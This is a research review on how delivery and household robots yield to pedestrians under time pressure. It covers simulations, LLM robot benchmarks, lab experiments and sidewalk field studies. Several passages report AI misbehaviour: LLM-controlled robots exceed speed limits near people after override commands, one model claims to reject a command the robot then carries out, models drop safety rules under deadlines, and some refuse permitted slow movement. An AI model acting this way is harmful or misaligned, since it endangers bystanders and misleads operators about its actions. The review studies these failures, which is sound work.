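The main experiment also favored mutual adjustment more than a street would, because the walkers used ORCA too and reliably made their share of the adjustment. A person with a walking frame beside a wall might not be able to do the same. The table is therefore weak evidence that robots should share the adjustment with such a person, but reasonable evidence that "pull over and wait" needs testing before anyone treats it as the safe choice.

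### When the pedestrians are in a hurry

To isolate time pressure, Tan and colleagues took 202 personas whose records listed no rush or moderate time pressure. They changed that entry to "Deadline", kept everything else the same, and had the language model answer the questions again. At least one answer changed for 201 of the 202. The resulting walkers then went through the same encounters from the same starting positions.

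In the same physical setting, one strategy sometimes beat another with the unhurried walkers but lost to it with the hurried ones. This reversal occurred in 22.4% of comparisons when strategies were ranked by mean pedestrian delay and 23.9% when ranked by worst-tenth delay, but only 8.6% when ranked by robot travel time.

Robots that used late avoidance or mutual adjustment delayed hurried walkers less than unhurried ones, but robots that used early yielding delayed hurried walkers more. Urgency affects a walker's speed and readiness to yield, so a hurried walker probably slows less for a robot that is still moving. This saves little time with an early-yielding robot, which was going to wait anyway, and a faster walker may reach the robot before it has finished pulling over.

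The other reason is that the strategies already delayed pedestrians by similar amounts. Suppose late avoidance delays unhurried people by 1.25 seconds and early yielding delays them by 1.06. If hurry lowers the first delay by 0.15 seconds and raises the second by 0.15, the order reverses. The robot's average travel times with these two strategies differed by 5.5 seconds, so changes of 0.15 seconds would not reverse their order.

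A reversal can be as small as 0.03 seconds, which no pedestrian would notice, because the study treats two delays as tied only if they are within 0.02 seconds of each other. The 22.4% shows that a ranking based on one group of pedestrians is unreliable for another, but not that choosing the wrong strategy delays people much.

The pattern persisted when Tan and colleagues changed parts of the simulation, though the rates varied considerably. With a second language model, reversal rates were 25.6% for mean delay and 9.1% for robot travel time. With a different model of how people walk, tested in a smaller set of encounters without obstacles, they were 35.2% and 2.4%. For a given strategy, mean delay varied between groups of walkers by 2.23 seconds in the narrowest spaces and 0.50 seconds in the widest, but some of that difference came from settings in which robots failed to finish.

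The largest weakness is that nobody has checked the personas against real people. Tan and colleagues did not base the walkers' settings on observations of how people with those traits move around robots, and they warn against reading the result as the effect of deadlines on real pedestrians. The simulation also represents every walker as a disk. The disks for the 45 personas with mobility needs are slower, but they lack the extra width of a wheelchair or walking frame that caused the problem at the construction fence. The robot is given everyone's exact position, so it never fails to yield because it didn't detect someone.

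The robot had a preset speed of 0.6 or 1.0 meters per second and no penalty for a late delivery, so it was under no time pressure. The study therefore covers only time pressure on people, such as someone late for a bus, and it can't show what happens when a company tightens its delivery times.

### What a household robot chooses

The robots in PopNavShift followed fixed strategies. Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, to decide what to do next. Such a model may have to choose between finishing a task and accommodating a person, even if nobody wrote a rule for that situation.

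*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested these choices with a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes. Each scene has a computer-generated picture from the robot's viewpoint, a short description of the situation, and an average of about seven possible actions. Language models wrote the scenes, using details about real survey respondents in 64 countries, and labeled each action with the value it puts first. Filters and a manual check of the images removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

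In one scene, a robot clearing a storage area for a shelving unit arrives with an empty bin and finds the owner absorbed in personal mementos from an open box. The robot could keep clearing or give her time. The benchmark has separate labels for task efficiency and accommodation of human behavior. Efficiency comes first in 7.83% of the 59,612 actions and accommodation in 22.14%. But no scene appears both with and without a deadline, so the benchmark can't show whether time pressure changes the choice.

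Han and colleagues tested ten models of a kind that robotics researchers use, most of them small. Each model selected one action as the most appropriate. The researchers summarized the choices with Bradley-Terry scores, which give each value a strength *w* such that the models favor value *i* over value *j* with probability *w*ᵢ/(*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ). They therefore favor a value three times as strong as another 75% of the time. Safety and accommodation consistently scored high, and privacy scored low. By default, these models seem to accommodate people.

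The models were much worse at following instructions about values. They chose a correct action 65% to 80% of the time when the instruction matched the value they already favored. When it conflicted with their default choice, accuracy fell to between 13.4% and 24.6%, compared with about 20% for picking at random. Even when a model could correctly name the value behind an action, it followed a conflicting instruction less than 30% of the time.

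An owner who tells such a robot to hurry or to be more patient might therefore see little change. Ignoring an instruction to hurry would sometimes protect a bystander. These scores combine all ten values, so they don't show how often an instruction to be efficient overrides accommodation. After further training on the benchmark, one model's accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78%, so a manufacturer could probably train a robot to put either efficiency or accommodation first.

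Choosing an action from a list is also easier than controlling a robot. *SayDo* (2026) compares what six models say an imagined robot should do with what they do when they control a simulated arm. The share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14% when the models described what to do to 47% when they controlled the arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, while the closed models showed no measurable rise. A model that answers well in a test like RobotValues may therefore still behave badly when it controls a robot in a hallway.

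### Asking for speed near a person

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) comes closest to testing a robot under time pressure beside a bystander. Language models controlled a humanoid robot's movements and were given a short list of safety rules. The robot could move at no more than 30% of its maximum speed if a person was less than one meter away, and had to stop if the person was less than half a meter away. Other rules covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace.

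An operator then issued 100 scripted commands per session, including requests to go faster with someone nearby and override attempts such as "ignore the slow speed and just move there." The main tests used text commands and made-up sensor readings. Each of four models completed five sessions with the full conversation in memory and five with only recent messages and a summary.

| Model | Rule violations in 500 commands, full memory | Rule violations in 500 commands, shortened memory |
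|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

Shortening the memory nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations, and 72% of the violations with shortened memory were movements above the speed limit near the person. In one case with full memory, the person was 0.6 meters away and the operator asked for 50% speed. The model replied that it had rejected the command, but the robot moved at 50% anyway, a violation that checking only the written replies would have missed.

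The models that seldom broke the rules often failed to move the robot slowly when they should have. Slowing to the speed limit was the right response to a fast command when a person was between half a meter and one meter away, which happened 17 times per session. With full memory, Gemini slowed the robot to the limit an average of only 1.8 times per session and mostly refused to move. Claude never slowed it to the limit in three sessions, but did so 13 to 15 times in each of the other two.

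Bajrami and colleagues count these refusals as excessive caution that makes the robot less productive. For a bystander, the effect depends on where the robot is standing. If it is blocking a doorway, moving slowly out of the way would help more than refusing. The benchmark measures speed and distance but not whether the person can get past.

A physics simulation of the robot gave similar results. A larger Qwen model, tested only in this simulation, broke no rules but refused 62% of commands. All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025 and are fairly small, so newer ones may do better.

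With full memory, the three cloud models typically took four to six seconds to carry out a command. A robot moving at one meter per second travels four to six meters in that time. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary fixed software enforce the speed limit and the stop, and that the language model make the decisions that can wait.

Models may be more cautious on real hardware, so simulations could overstate how readily they will act near people, at least for some tasks. *LEASH* (2026) reports that in simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks with a person present. On a physical robot arm, every model tested except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks with a person present, without moving the arm.

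### Deadlines without bystanders

A deadline differs slightly from an operator's demand for speed because it gives the robot a reason to hurry even if nobody mentions it again. Some evidence from software suggests that deadlines affect language models. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave models tasks such as planning a trip under a strict no-flight rule when only a flight could meet the deadline. Under such pressure, models gave up safety rules to complete the task, and models with stronger reasoning were quicker to produce justifications for it. Some of the tasks had no permitted solution, so the right answer was to refuse, whereas a robot blocked by a pedestrian is usually permitted to arrive late.

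The available tests for robots tend to include either a deadline or a bystander, but not both. In *DeliveryBench* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), models work as food couriers in simulated cities. They earn a base payment and a bonus that depends partly on punctuality, and their main score is profit per hour. The other measures include on-time deliveries, food quality and customer ratings, but none covers delaying or endangering people on the way. A courier that never yielded would not score lower on these measures unless a collision damaged the food.

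In *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), hospital staff and visitors walk through the simulated scenes. A robot fails a step if its own movement closes the gap to a person by more than five millimeters once they are within 30 centimeters of each other. It doesn't fail under this rule if the person closes the gap, which is a useful distinction. But no step has a time limit, even in chores that involve a crash trolley or urgent specimens, and the simulation pauses while the model computes its next action. Only two of the first 15 runs, which used recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, completed all five steps of a chore. Jena and colleagues have not yet analyzed how often robots got too close to people.

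A test of yielding under time pressure would combine these designs by running the same encounter with and without a deadline, keeping the clock running while the model computes its response, and measuring the delay to both the bystander and the robot.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) simulates a rescue agent that does not use a language model. The agent turns aside to help another victim only if it can still reach its assigned victim before the deadline. If the robot at the construction fence followed this rule, it would wait 12 seconds for the person with the walking frame when it had 20 seconds to spare, but would go first when it had only 10. For a meal delivery, when people get to pass would depend on the company's schedule.

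### Passing on somebody's hurry

Some systems are meant to make a robot act differently when its user is in a hurry. In *COMMET*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed a household robot that detects when a person is in its way and chooses a response based on the user's stored preferences. In their example, the robot has to put an apple in a sink where someone is washing their hands. It could wait, use another sink, ask the user for help or tell the person to leave. Li and colleagues consider it best to tell the person to leave if the user is in a hurry. The user rates the urgency of sample situations in advance, but the person at the sink has no say in the robot's choice.

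The robot also has to detect the conflict. The best version of the system correctly identified 77% of conflicts, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. The conflicts included missing objects, interruptions and people in the way. If the system were equally accurate on blocked paths, the robot would miss or misclassify nearly a quarter of them, whether or not the user was in a hurry.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a language model to turn requests such as "Please be quick" into weights for a driverless car's planner. The planner's penalty for collision risk has two parts. One multiplies the probability of a collision by an adjustable weight. The other is a very large fixed penalty that applies when the probability exceeds 5%. The language model can't change the fixed penalty, so a passenger's request to hurry can change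 how heavily the planner counts risks below 5% but can't remove that limit.

This can happen even if the language model doesn't change the collision rating. The model rates each of six weights from 1 to 10, and the software divides each rating by the average of all six. Suppose all six ratings are 5, and the model raises only the speed rating to 10. The average rises to 5.83, so the weight on collision risk falls by 14%. The passenger has to approve a plain-language description of the change, but it doesn't include the weights.

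Another simulated car, in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), accepts a command to drive fast. It still responded to red lights and pedestrian crossings, and it had no collisions in 25 test episodes at an average speed of 4.5 meters per second. With so few episodes, the true collision rate could be as high as 11% per episode at 95% confidence.

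## Experiments with people

In experiments, researchers can measure how real pedestrians react to a robot and ask them how the encounter felt. In most experiments, one participant at a time meets a robot that moves aside, signals, stops or keeps going. The results show a good deal about which of these actions people prefer, but hardly anything about robots that are short of time, because few researchers have given the robot a reason to hurry.

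### Moving aside early

In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot built for the apartment buildings of Toyota Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji. The robot is 65 centimeters wide and 125 tall, and normally travels at 0.4 meters per second. Its cameras and laser scanners can detect someone eight meters away. The robot then moves from the middle of the corridor to the left, the customary side in Japan, and keeps going.

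The team chose eight meters after a pilot study with ten people. At two and four meters, the robot swerved so abruptly that people felt less safe. Six meters still felt uncomfortably close, and at ten meters some people didn't understand why the robot was moving.

The distance at which the robot reacts matters because it can move sideways at no more than 0.2 meters per second, so shifting by 30 centimeters takes at least a second and a half. When the robot and a person walking at 1.4 meters per second approach each other, they cover the last 1.2 meters between them in about 0.7 seconds. A robot that reacts at 1.2 meters can slow down or stop, but it can't get out of the way in time. If it reacts at eight meters, it has more than four seconds.

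In the main study, 42 Toyota employees each walked 15 meters through a mock corridor while the robot came the other way. Shiba and colleagues compared moving aside early with keeping a constant speed, slowing down at 1.2 meters and stopping at 1.2 meters. Participants rated moving aside early as safer and smoother than all three alternatives, with average scores of 5.15 out of 7 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness. They also found it more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, but not significantly more polite than stopping.

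People did not walk any faster when the robot moved aside early, which is consistent with PopNavShift, where early yielding also saved pedestrians little time. In the corridor, the benefit was that the encounter felt better. One participant disliked the stopping robot because "it also kind of stops me," although the walking times show no such slowdown.

In the three alternatives, the robot was already on the left but traveled 20 centimeters farther from the wall than the robot that moved aside early. The robot that moved aside early therefore gave participants more room as well as more notice, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two on the ratings.

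At blind corners, where the robot couldn't see anyone from eight meters away, no strategy was clearly best. Some participants liked a robot that showed it had noticed them there, while others preferred one that carried on smoothly. Warehouse workers seem to want robots to show they have noticed people. Fraune and Knepper's *But where are you going?* combined five studies at a large warehouse and found that workers cared most about how robots moved, including whether the robots gave people priority and indicated when they had sensed someone.

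Shiba and colleagues excluded one participant from the analysis for clearly provoking the robot. This is reasonable in a study of comfort, but it removes the kind of person the crossing game is about. The volunteers who deliberately tested the emergency handle in Soni and Fox's experiment were also people of this kind.

### Passing robots during a fire alarm

In an evacuation, pedestrians are in a hurry, and so are any robots that have to leave the building. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, built a virtual hotel at the University of Bristol and had 56 people escape from it on a computer. After a fire alarm, each participant left a room and went down a corridor, 2.2 meters wide and 30 meters long, that contained four robots. For half the participants, the corridor walls had niches, each large enough for one robot.

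Everyone experienced four strategies and then ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| What the robots did | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Pulled over to the walls, or into the niches if there were any | 1.29 |
| Kept moving along the walls with the flow of people | 2.25 |
| Froze where they were | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest path down the middle | 3.55 |

Pulling over had a mean rank of 1.29, so at least seven in ten participants must have ranked it first. Freezing, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the industry's usual fallback, came third. It prevents collisions, but four robots stopped in a corridor are still in people's way.

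Participants also rated the shortest-path robots as the most selfish and obstructive, but the robots' apparent hurry may not be the only reason. For safety, every robot halved its speed when the participant was within five meters and stopped when the distance fell to 1.5 meters. A robot taking the shortest path therefore stopped in the middle of the corridor, where it was most in the way.

The niches roughly doubled the closest distance between participants and robots that pulled over, from 0.81 to 1.66 meters, and participants felt calmer. But when robots kept moving along the walls past empty niches, people reported more delay than in the corridor without niches, although the recorded movements showed no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues think people expected the robots to use the niches and resented it when they didn't. This is plausible, but the effect was small and the study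 didn't measure expectations.

These ranks measure preferences, not evacuation times. Each participant was alone with the robots, and Zhou and colleagues note that robots moving with the flow might do better in a crowd. Because the alarm went off in every trial, the experiment can't show whether urgency changed what people wanted. It also didn't include people who move slowly, since all 56 participants were between 18 and 34 and the software let everyone move at up to 2 meters per second in the corridor.

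### Signaling a side to distracted people

A robot that can't leave the corridor can at least make clear which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports two studies of this at the University of Michigan, with 45 people in each. The researchers used room dividers to build a hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long. Participants pretended to be factory inspectors and walked back and forth to put colored stickers on a pad at each end. Hello Robot's Stretch 2, a wheeled robot, always traveled in the opposite direction at up to 0.33 meters per second.

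The first study compared five versions of the robot's planner. One only avoided collisions and sent no signal. Another moved in a way that made its destination obvious. A third picked a passing side at random, steered toward it early and stuck to it. The remaining two adapted to the person. "Dynamic passing side" steered toward the side the person seemed less likely to take, and "Social Momentum" reinforced whichever passing side the robot and the person were already moving toward.

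In the second study, 45 new participants did the same job while distracted. They listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered comprehension questions on a phone as they walked. They encountered only the two adaptive planners and the one without a signal. Goyal and colleagues used the first study's participants as the undistracted comparison group.

The researchers measured how early the person and the robot settled who would pass where. At every moment, they calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the encounter as settled once that distance rose above 0.8 meters and stayed above it until the two passed each other. They also measured the robot's share of the avoidance. For each change in the robot's or the person's movement, they worked out how much closer the two would have come without it.

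| Planner | Settled before passing, undistracted | Settled before passing, distracted | Robot's share, undistracted | Robot's share, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s | 23% | 24% |
| Dynamic passing side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s | 19% | 23% |
| Random fixed side | 1.22 s | not tested | 18% | not tested |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 0.81 s | 14% | 20% |
| Destination | 0.08 s | not tested | 9% | not tested |

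When the robot signaled which side it would pass on, people had about an extra second to adjust, whether or not they were distracted. Signaling its destination did not help, probably because people in a hallway can already see that the robot is heading for the other end.

People also moved more smoothly. The researchers measured this by each participant's average acceleration, which is higher when someone keeps speeding up and slowing down. In the first study, average acceleration was lower with all three side-signaling planners than with no signal. Among distracted people, it was lower with both adaptive planners, but only the difference for Social Momentum was statistically significant.

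The undistracted participants rated the adaptive planners as more competent than the planner without a signal. The distracted participants rated all three about the same, so a company that relied on customer ratings might miss a difference in how people have to move.

People did more than three quarters of the avoiding, even when the robot used the best planner. These robots made it easier for people to get out of the way, but none of them yielded.

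The distraction was also fairly mild. It roughly doubled people's reported mental demand and slowed their walking from 1.11 to 0.96 meters per second, but 91% still answered every question correctly. Goyal and colleagues note that the robot's low speed probably let people concentrate on the phone without fear of being hit. They found no evidence that distraction changed the benefit of signaling, but this doesn't show that the benefit is the same.

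### A formula for inattention

Behind these planners is a model of what the pedestrian believes. The pedestrian watches the robot and guesses which of several options it is pursuing, such as passing on the left or on the right. Each option *g* has a cost *C*(*g*), which is low if the robot's movement so far fits that option well. The pedestrian believes in option *g* with probability

*P*(*g*) = exp(−*C*(*g*)/*λ*) / Σ exp(−*C*(*g*′)/*λ*)

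where the sum runs over all the options. The parameter *λ* represents inattention.

Suppose the robot has been drifting left, so that the cost is 1 for left and 3 for right. With *λ* = 1, the pedestrian is 88% sure that the robot will pass on the left. This falls to 62% with *λ* = 4 and to 52% with *λ* = 20. As *λ* rises further, every exponent approaches zero and the options approach equal probability, here 50% each. As *λ* approaches zero, the pedestrian becomes certain of the option with the lowest cost.

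With two options, the belief depends only on the difference between their costs, divided by *λ*. To make the pedestrian with *λ* = 4 as sure as the one with *λ* = 1, the robot has to increase the difference from 2 to 8, for instance by swerving earlier and wider. That takes space and usually time, so an operator in a hurry could reduce the planner's weight on signaling. If *λ* is very high, no movement affects the belief, and the robot has to resolve the conflict without the pedestrian's help.

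Goyal and colleagues did not test this formula directly. They distracted people but did not adjust *λ* in the robot's planner to match, and they leave estimating *λ* during an encounter to future work.

The older and simpler planner in *Social Navigation Planning Based on People's Awareness of Robots* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) kept a robot farther away from people who had not made eye contact with it. The robot counted someone as aware only after they had looked at it for five seconds, in which an ordinary walker covers seven meters. Most passersby would therefore count as unaware, which is safer than wrongly counting them as aware. The robot would also give blind pedestrians the extra room.

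But people who are aware of a robot can't always move out of its way. A wheelchair user who has watched the robot for five seconds may still have nowhere to go, yet Kim and colleagues' rule would let the robot come closer to them. Similarly, a low *λ* means that the pedestrian knows what the robot is going to do, but they may be unable to respond.

### Hurried and distracted people at the curb

*Impacts of visual and cognitive distractions and time pressure on pedestrian crossing* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2022) compared how hurry and distraction affect pedestrians, using a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds. Sixty people walked across a projected one-lane road, 3.5 meters wide, with cars coming at 30 miles per hour. The cars never yielded, so participants had to choose among gaps of one to eight seconds.

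Each participant crossed under four conditions. The first was a plain crossing. In the second, the hurried condition, participants saw timers and were told to cross as quickly as possible without running or being unsafe. In the third, they searched for arrows on a phone, and in the fourth, they listened to a series of numbers and repeated the one before the latest.

Tian and colleagues judged each crossing by the time left in the gap when the person reached the other side. Someone who steps out with 2.7 seconds of the gap remaining and takes 2.5 seconds to cross has 0.2 seconds to spare. They called a crossing safe if more than 1.5 seconds were left, unsafe if there was less, and a near-collision if the gap was too short to finish crossing.

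People in a hurry accepted smaller gaps, and many took a three-second gap when a longer one was coming. But they also stepped out 0.18 seconds sooner and crossed 0.1 seconds faster. Near-collisions fell from 20.7% of crossings to 9.9%, while unsafe crossings rose from 28.9% to 44.3% and safe crossings fell from about 50% to 46%.

The two distractions affected people differently from hurry and from each other. People using the phone crossed more slowly, and a few turned down a five-second gap and then took a four-second one. People with the listening task accepted smaller gaps and stepped out sooner, but walked more slowly. Unsafe crossings rose to 34.0% with the phone and 36.4% with the listening task.

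The result for listening is the less certain of the two. Ma, Yan and Ma (2026) say in *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing* that how mental load affects crossing is still debated. Some of the earlier studies they review found that people started crossing later, looked at traffic less or were more likely to be hit, while others found no significant effect.

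When a driverless car approaches a crossing, its planner should therefore allow for hurried people stepping out earlier than usual and distracted people taking longer to get clear. Predictions based on an average pedestrian will be wrong for both groups.

Hurried participants partly made up for the smaller gaps by moving faster, which a slow person can't do. Someone who walks with a frame at half a meter per second needs seven seconds to cross this road. Only the eight-second gap would be long enough, and crossing in it would still count as unsafe. Everyone in Tian and colleagues' study reported having no serious mobility problems.

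Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether hurrying people keep their safety margin. In the Leeds experiment, people in a hurry had more time to spare for any given gap. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual-reality study of people crossing in front of automated port vehicles, found that time pressure shortened the margin, but without a significant rise in collisions or near misses. It also cites evidence that a long wait makes people take risks even when they have no deadline. If that holds on streets, a vehicle that makes someone wait to save a few seconds may lead that person to take more risks with the next vehicle. The paper recommends building some slack into schedules and making it clear when a vehicle is yielding.

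### When the robot claims priority

*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) came close to testing a robot in a hurry. A small robot and a participant crossed paths at right angles in a room, and the robot's planner weighted the effort of each. In half the trials, the person's effort counted twice as much as the robot's. In the other half, the robot's effort counted five times as much as the person's, roughly as it would if the robot were late with a delivery.

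Participants didn't know in advance who had priority. In one version the robot signaled this through a vibrating device they wore, with three short pulses for "you go first" and one long pulse for "I go first." In another it relied only on planning its movements so that people could understand them. In the simplest version it avoided collisions without predicting what the person would do.

| How the robot communicated | Person walked in front when the person had priority | Person walked in front when the robot had priority |
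|---|---|---|
| Vibration and movement | 94% | 11% |
| Movement only | 72% | 50% |
| Plain collision avoidance | 33% | 55% |

When the robot had priority and signalled this only through its movement, half the people walked in front of it anyway. With plain collision avoidance, the robot slowed down so late when yielding that two-thirds of people gave way to it instead, which wasted time for both.

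With the vibration signal, people walked an average of 6.42 meters when they had priority and 6.64 meters when the robot did, so letting the robot go first added about 22 centimeters to their walk. They trusted the signaling robot most, at 6.6 out of 7. But each trust score covers both the trials where the person had priority and those where the robot did, so it doesn't show whether people minded going second. The study had only 12 participants, all aged 23 to 33. They had a vibrating device, which a stranger on a sidewalk would not have, and the researchers had taught them what the vibrations meant.

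Che and colleagues' robot claimed priority without giving a reason. The only known experiment that varies the urgency of a robot's task took place online. In *Investigating perceived task urgency as justification*, 129 people rated and compared ten tasks that a robot might perform. Participants saw tasks with more time pressure as more urgent, and urgency affected who they thought should go first when a robot and a human were in each other's way. When both tasks were equally urgent, participants gave priority to the human more often.

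People do accept urgency as a reason, at least in a questionnaire, where nobody had to stand and wait for the robot. The result also doesn't show how people respond once they have heard the same reason many times. If a company had its robots announce every meal as urgent, pedestrians would soon stop believing them.

No known experiment of this kind has used a hospital robot in a corridor, not even one carrying an emergency drug. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) looks at a related problem with delivery robots that need someone to load them or take what they bring. When a robot makes a request at a busy moment, it avoids a wait but takes time from a nurse. The paper cites earlier work linking interruptions of nurses with medication errors, and notes that nobody seems to have measured how dispatch rules spread the robots' requests over busy and quiet periods.

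A company can also save time by making its robots faster. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 people walk toward a robot in a hallway 3.2 meters wide. The robot traveled at 1.4 meters per second for half of them and at 2.8 meters per second, or about 6 miles per hour, for the other half. A hidden operator steered it around the participants, who believed it was driving itself.

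Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at twice that speed. The drop is modest, and the two groups had just 16 people each. Comfort also fell sharply when the robot came within about half a meter. The participants were volunteers, most of them familiar with robots, and Jafari and colleagues expected them to be more positive than the general public.

### Who took part

| Study | Participants | Ages | Where they came from |
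|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 45 and 45 | Average 22 and 24 | Mostly a university |
| Zhou and colleagues | 56 | 18–34 | Two universities |
| Shiba and colleagues | 42 | 20s to 50s | Company employees |
| Che and colleagues | 12 | 23–33 | Not stated |
| Jafari and colleagues | 32 | 23–41 | Social media groups |
| Tian and colleagues | 60 | 18–68 | A driving simulator's volunteer pool |

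Only the Leeds study is known to have included anyone over 60. None of the six studies reports a participant who was blind or used a wheelchair or walking frame, and none included children. Shiba et al. and Zhou et al. both say future studies should include children and older people, and the Toyota team adds people with disabilities.

Including people with limited mobility would make the results more representative and could also change them. In the Michigan study, young adults did at least three-quarters of the avoiding, and someone with a walking frame may be unable to do that much.

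Toyota's favored strategy might not work for a wheelchair user. The team planned for corridors 1.6 meters wide, and the robot takes up 65 centimeters. Even if the robot is right against the wall, only 95 centimeters remain, and a wheelchair user needs about 91. In practice the robot would have to wait elsewhere until the wheelchair user had passed, a strategy the study didn't test.

Interviews with disabled people can reveal problems like these, but they can't measure how much room or time a person needs. Experiments could measure this, and older people are willing to take part in them. For *Perceptions of Speed and Risk*, researchers in Sydney recruited 85 people aged 70 to 90 for a road-crossing test. They built a short road in a laboratory and used a cable to pull a mock car along it at no more than 0.7 meters per second. The car was made of Styrofoam and aluminum. But the study excluded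 people with major muscle, bone or joint impairments.

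## Field studies of robots on public sidewalks

Researchers interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, aged 19 to 52, by video call about what they expect when a sidewalk robot comes toward them. Twelve used wheelchairs, a group missing from the experiments. Participants watched a video of a delivery robot, looked at pictures of others, and discussed how the robot's size and speed, the width of the sidewalk, slopes, crowds and weather would affect them. They didn't need to have met a robot before, so many of their answers are predictions that field observers still have to check.

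All 15 participants worried about robots that didn't change course, because sidewalks have little room to spare. Five said they would back up or leave the sidewalk to let the robot pass, and three said they would go onto grass or uneven ground. Returning to the sidewalk can be harder than leaving it, since a wheelchair may sink into wet grass or be unable to climb the curb. Everyone called curb cuts, the short ramps between sidewalk and street, irreplaceable. One woman said that if she met a line of robots near a curb cut, she might stop even if she had something urgent to do.

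Three participants said that a robot that stops for people may stop exactly where a wheelchair user is heading, rather than clearing the way. Changing direction in a manual wheelchair takes effort and time.

Nine participants wanted robots to announce themselves when they turned, changed speed or came near. Four wanted a way to make a robot leave the sidewalk, such as a button or a spoken command. Others wanted a direct way to reach the operator, and instructions for moving a broken robot if nobody answered. These features would help someone who is already blocked, but they give that person one more thing to do. One participant warned that people would soon turn against robots that made them stop and spend time interacting with them.

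The researchers also interviewed eight roboticists, some of whom explained why companies leave such features out. One engineer said their company always started with "high impact, low effort" tasks and measured impact by the number of people affected. A feature for wheelchair users scores low by that measure, however much it matters to each of them. So a robot that isn't running late may still fail to make room because nobody built the feature.

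Not all customers want speed. In a design workshop that followed the interviews, a power-chair user said she would not mind if a grocery robot took three times as long as a human helper, because she would rather wait than inconvenience someone.

### Twenty-five hours in Pittsburgh

Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, studied a city pilot of Kiwibot delivery robots in Pittsburgh between June and December 2021. They made 16 visits, observed 25 hours of operation and interviewed eight passersby. The robots were about 45 centimeters wide, weighed about 34 pounds and had a top speed of 4 miles per hour. No more than three were active at once.

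The observers saw no collisions or near misses. They attribute this to quiet routes and to the robot stopping and waiting when people came too close. But they watched for only 25 hours, so the true rate could be as high as about one every eight hours, at 95% confidence. Incident reports from the whole pilot include a collision with a seated café customer, which the observers did not witness.

Most of the reported obstructions began with curiosity. Once, a robot stopped a foot or two from a mother and four children, who gathered around it for over a minute while the mother tried to get them moving. Together they blocked the sidewalk for anyone behind them. On another day, two boys pushed one robot about two feet, then stood in front of a second until an employee came over. Stopping kept the children from being hit, but it also made it easier for them to crowd around the robot.

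Dogs caused delays that would not appear in a count of direct conflicts. When two small dogs barked at a robot, their owner stepped into the street to keep them away from it. A cyclist swerved around her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. Four people changed course or speed, although only one of them was trying to get past the robot.

Observers rarely saw anyone with a visible disability. The one encounter they describe in detail took place at a crosswalk, where a woman in a wheelchair stopped halfway with her caretaker to watch a robot coming the other way. She rated the robot 5 out of 5 for safety because it stopped when something was in its way and stayed still until it had moved. The wheelchair users who were interviewed feared this same behavior. Both views make sense, since a crosswalk usually has room to go around a stopped robot and a narrow sidewalk may not.

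### Waiting for a helper

Some passersby in Pittsburgh helped the robots. One woman lifted a robot out of a rut and patted it. Another used her foot to free one from a grate after it sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME." A construction worker raised a vacuum tube lying across the sidewalk so that a robot could roll underneath. But one man posed his dog beside a stuck robot for a photograph and left the robot there. Weinberg and colleagues don't report how many people helped, so these cases don't show how often people do.

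In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), researchers secretly drove robots that appeared to need help on and near a university campus. Passersby stepped in 29 times over 15.5 hours. Fourteen people helped in 6.5 hours on a sidewalk with an average of 7.3 passersby per minute, and 10 helped in 5.5 hours on a busier path with 28.2 per minute.

Multiplying the averages by the hours gives about 2,850 passersby at the first site and 9,300 at the second. Roughly one in 200 helped on the quieter sidewalk and one in 930 on the busier path. The robot got help about twice an hour at both sites, even though the second had four times the foot traffic. The design of the robot's signals changed between rounds, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company that relied on strangers to free its robots could expect long waits, and a robot stuck in a narrow place delays other people in the meantime.

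### What people post

Online videos suggest that people help robots far more often. For *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024), Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues at two Sydney universities searched TikTok in November 2022 and found 612 videos. They kept 117 after removing duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes and other unsuitable clips, and they also analyzed 2,067 comments. Passersby helped in 13 of the 14 videos that showed a robot unable to continue by itself.

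At least 11 of the 13 helpers were filming or knew that someone else was. People have more reason to film and post a video of themselves freeing a robot than of themselves walking past one. The figure of 13 out of 14 therefore describes posted videos and is weak evidence of how likely a stuck robot is to get help.

People on the sidewalk changed course for robots 20 times and stopped for them 8 times. One person stepped into the roadway and two stepped onto a lawn. An elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way around a robot. Three friends broke off their conversation and scattered when another robot came through.

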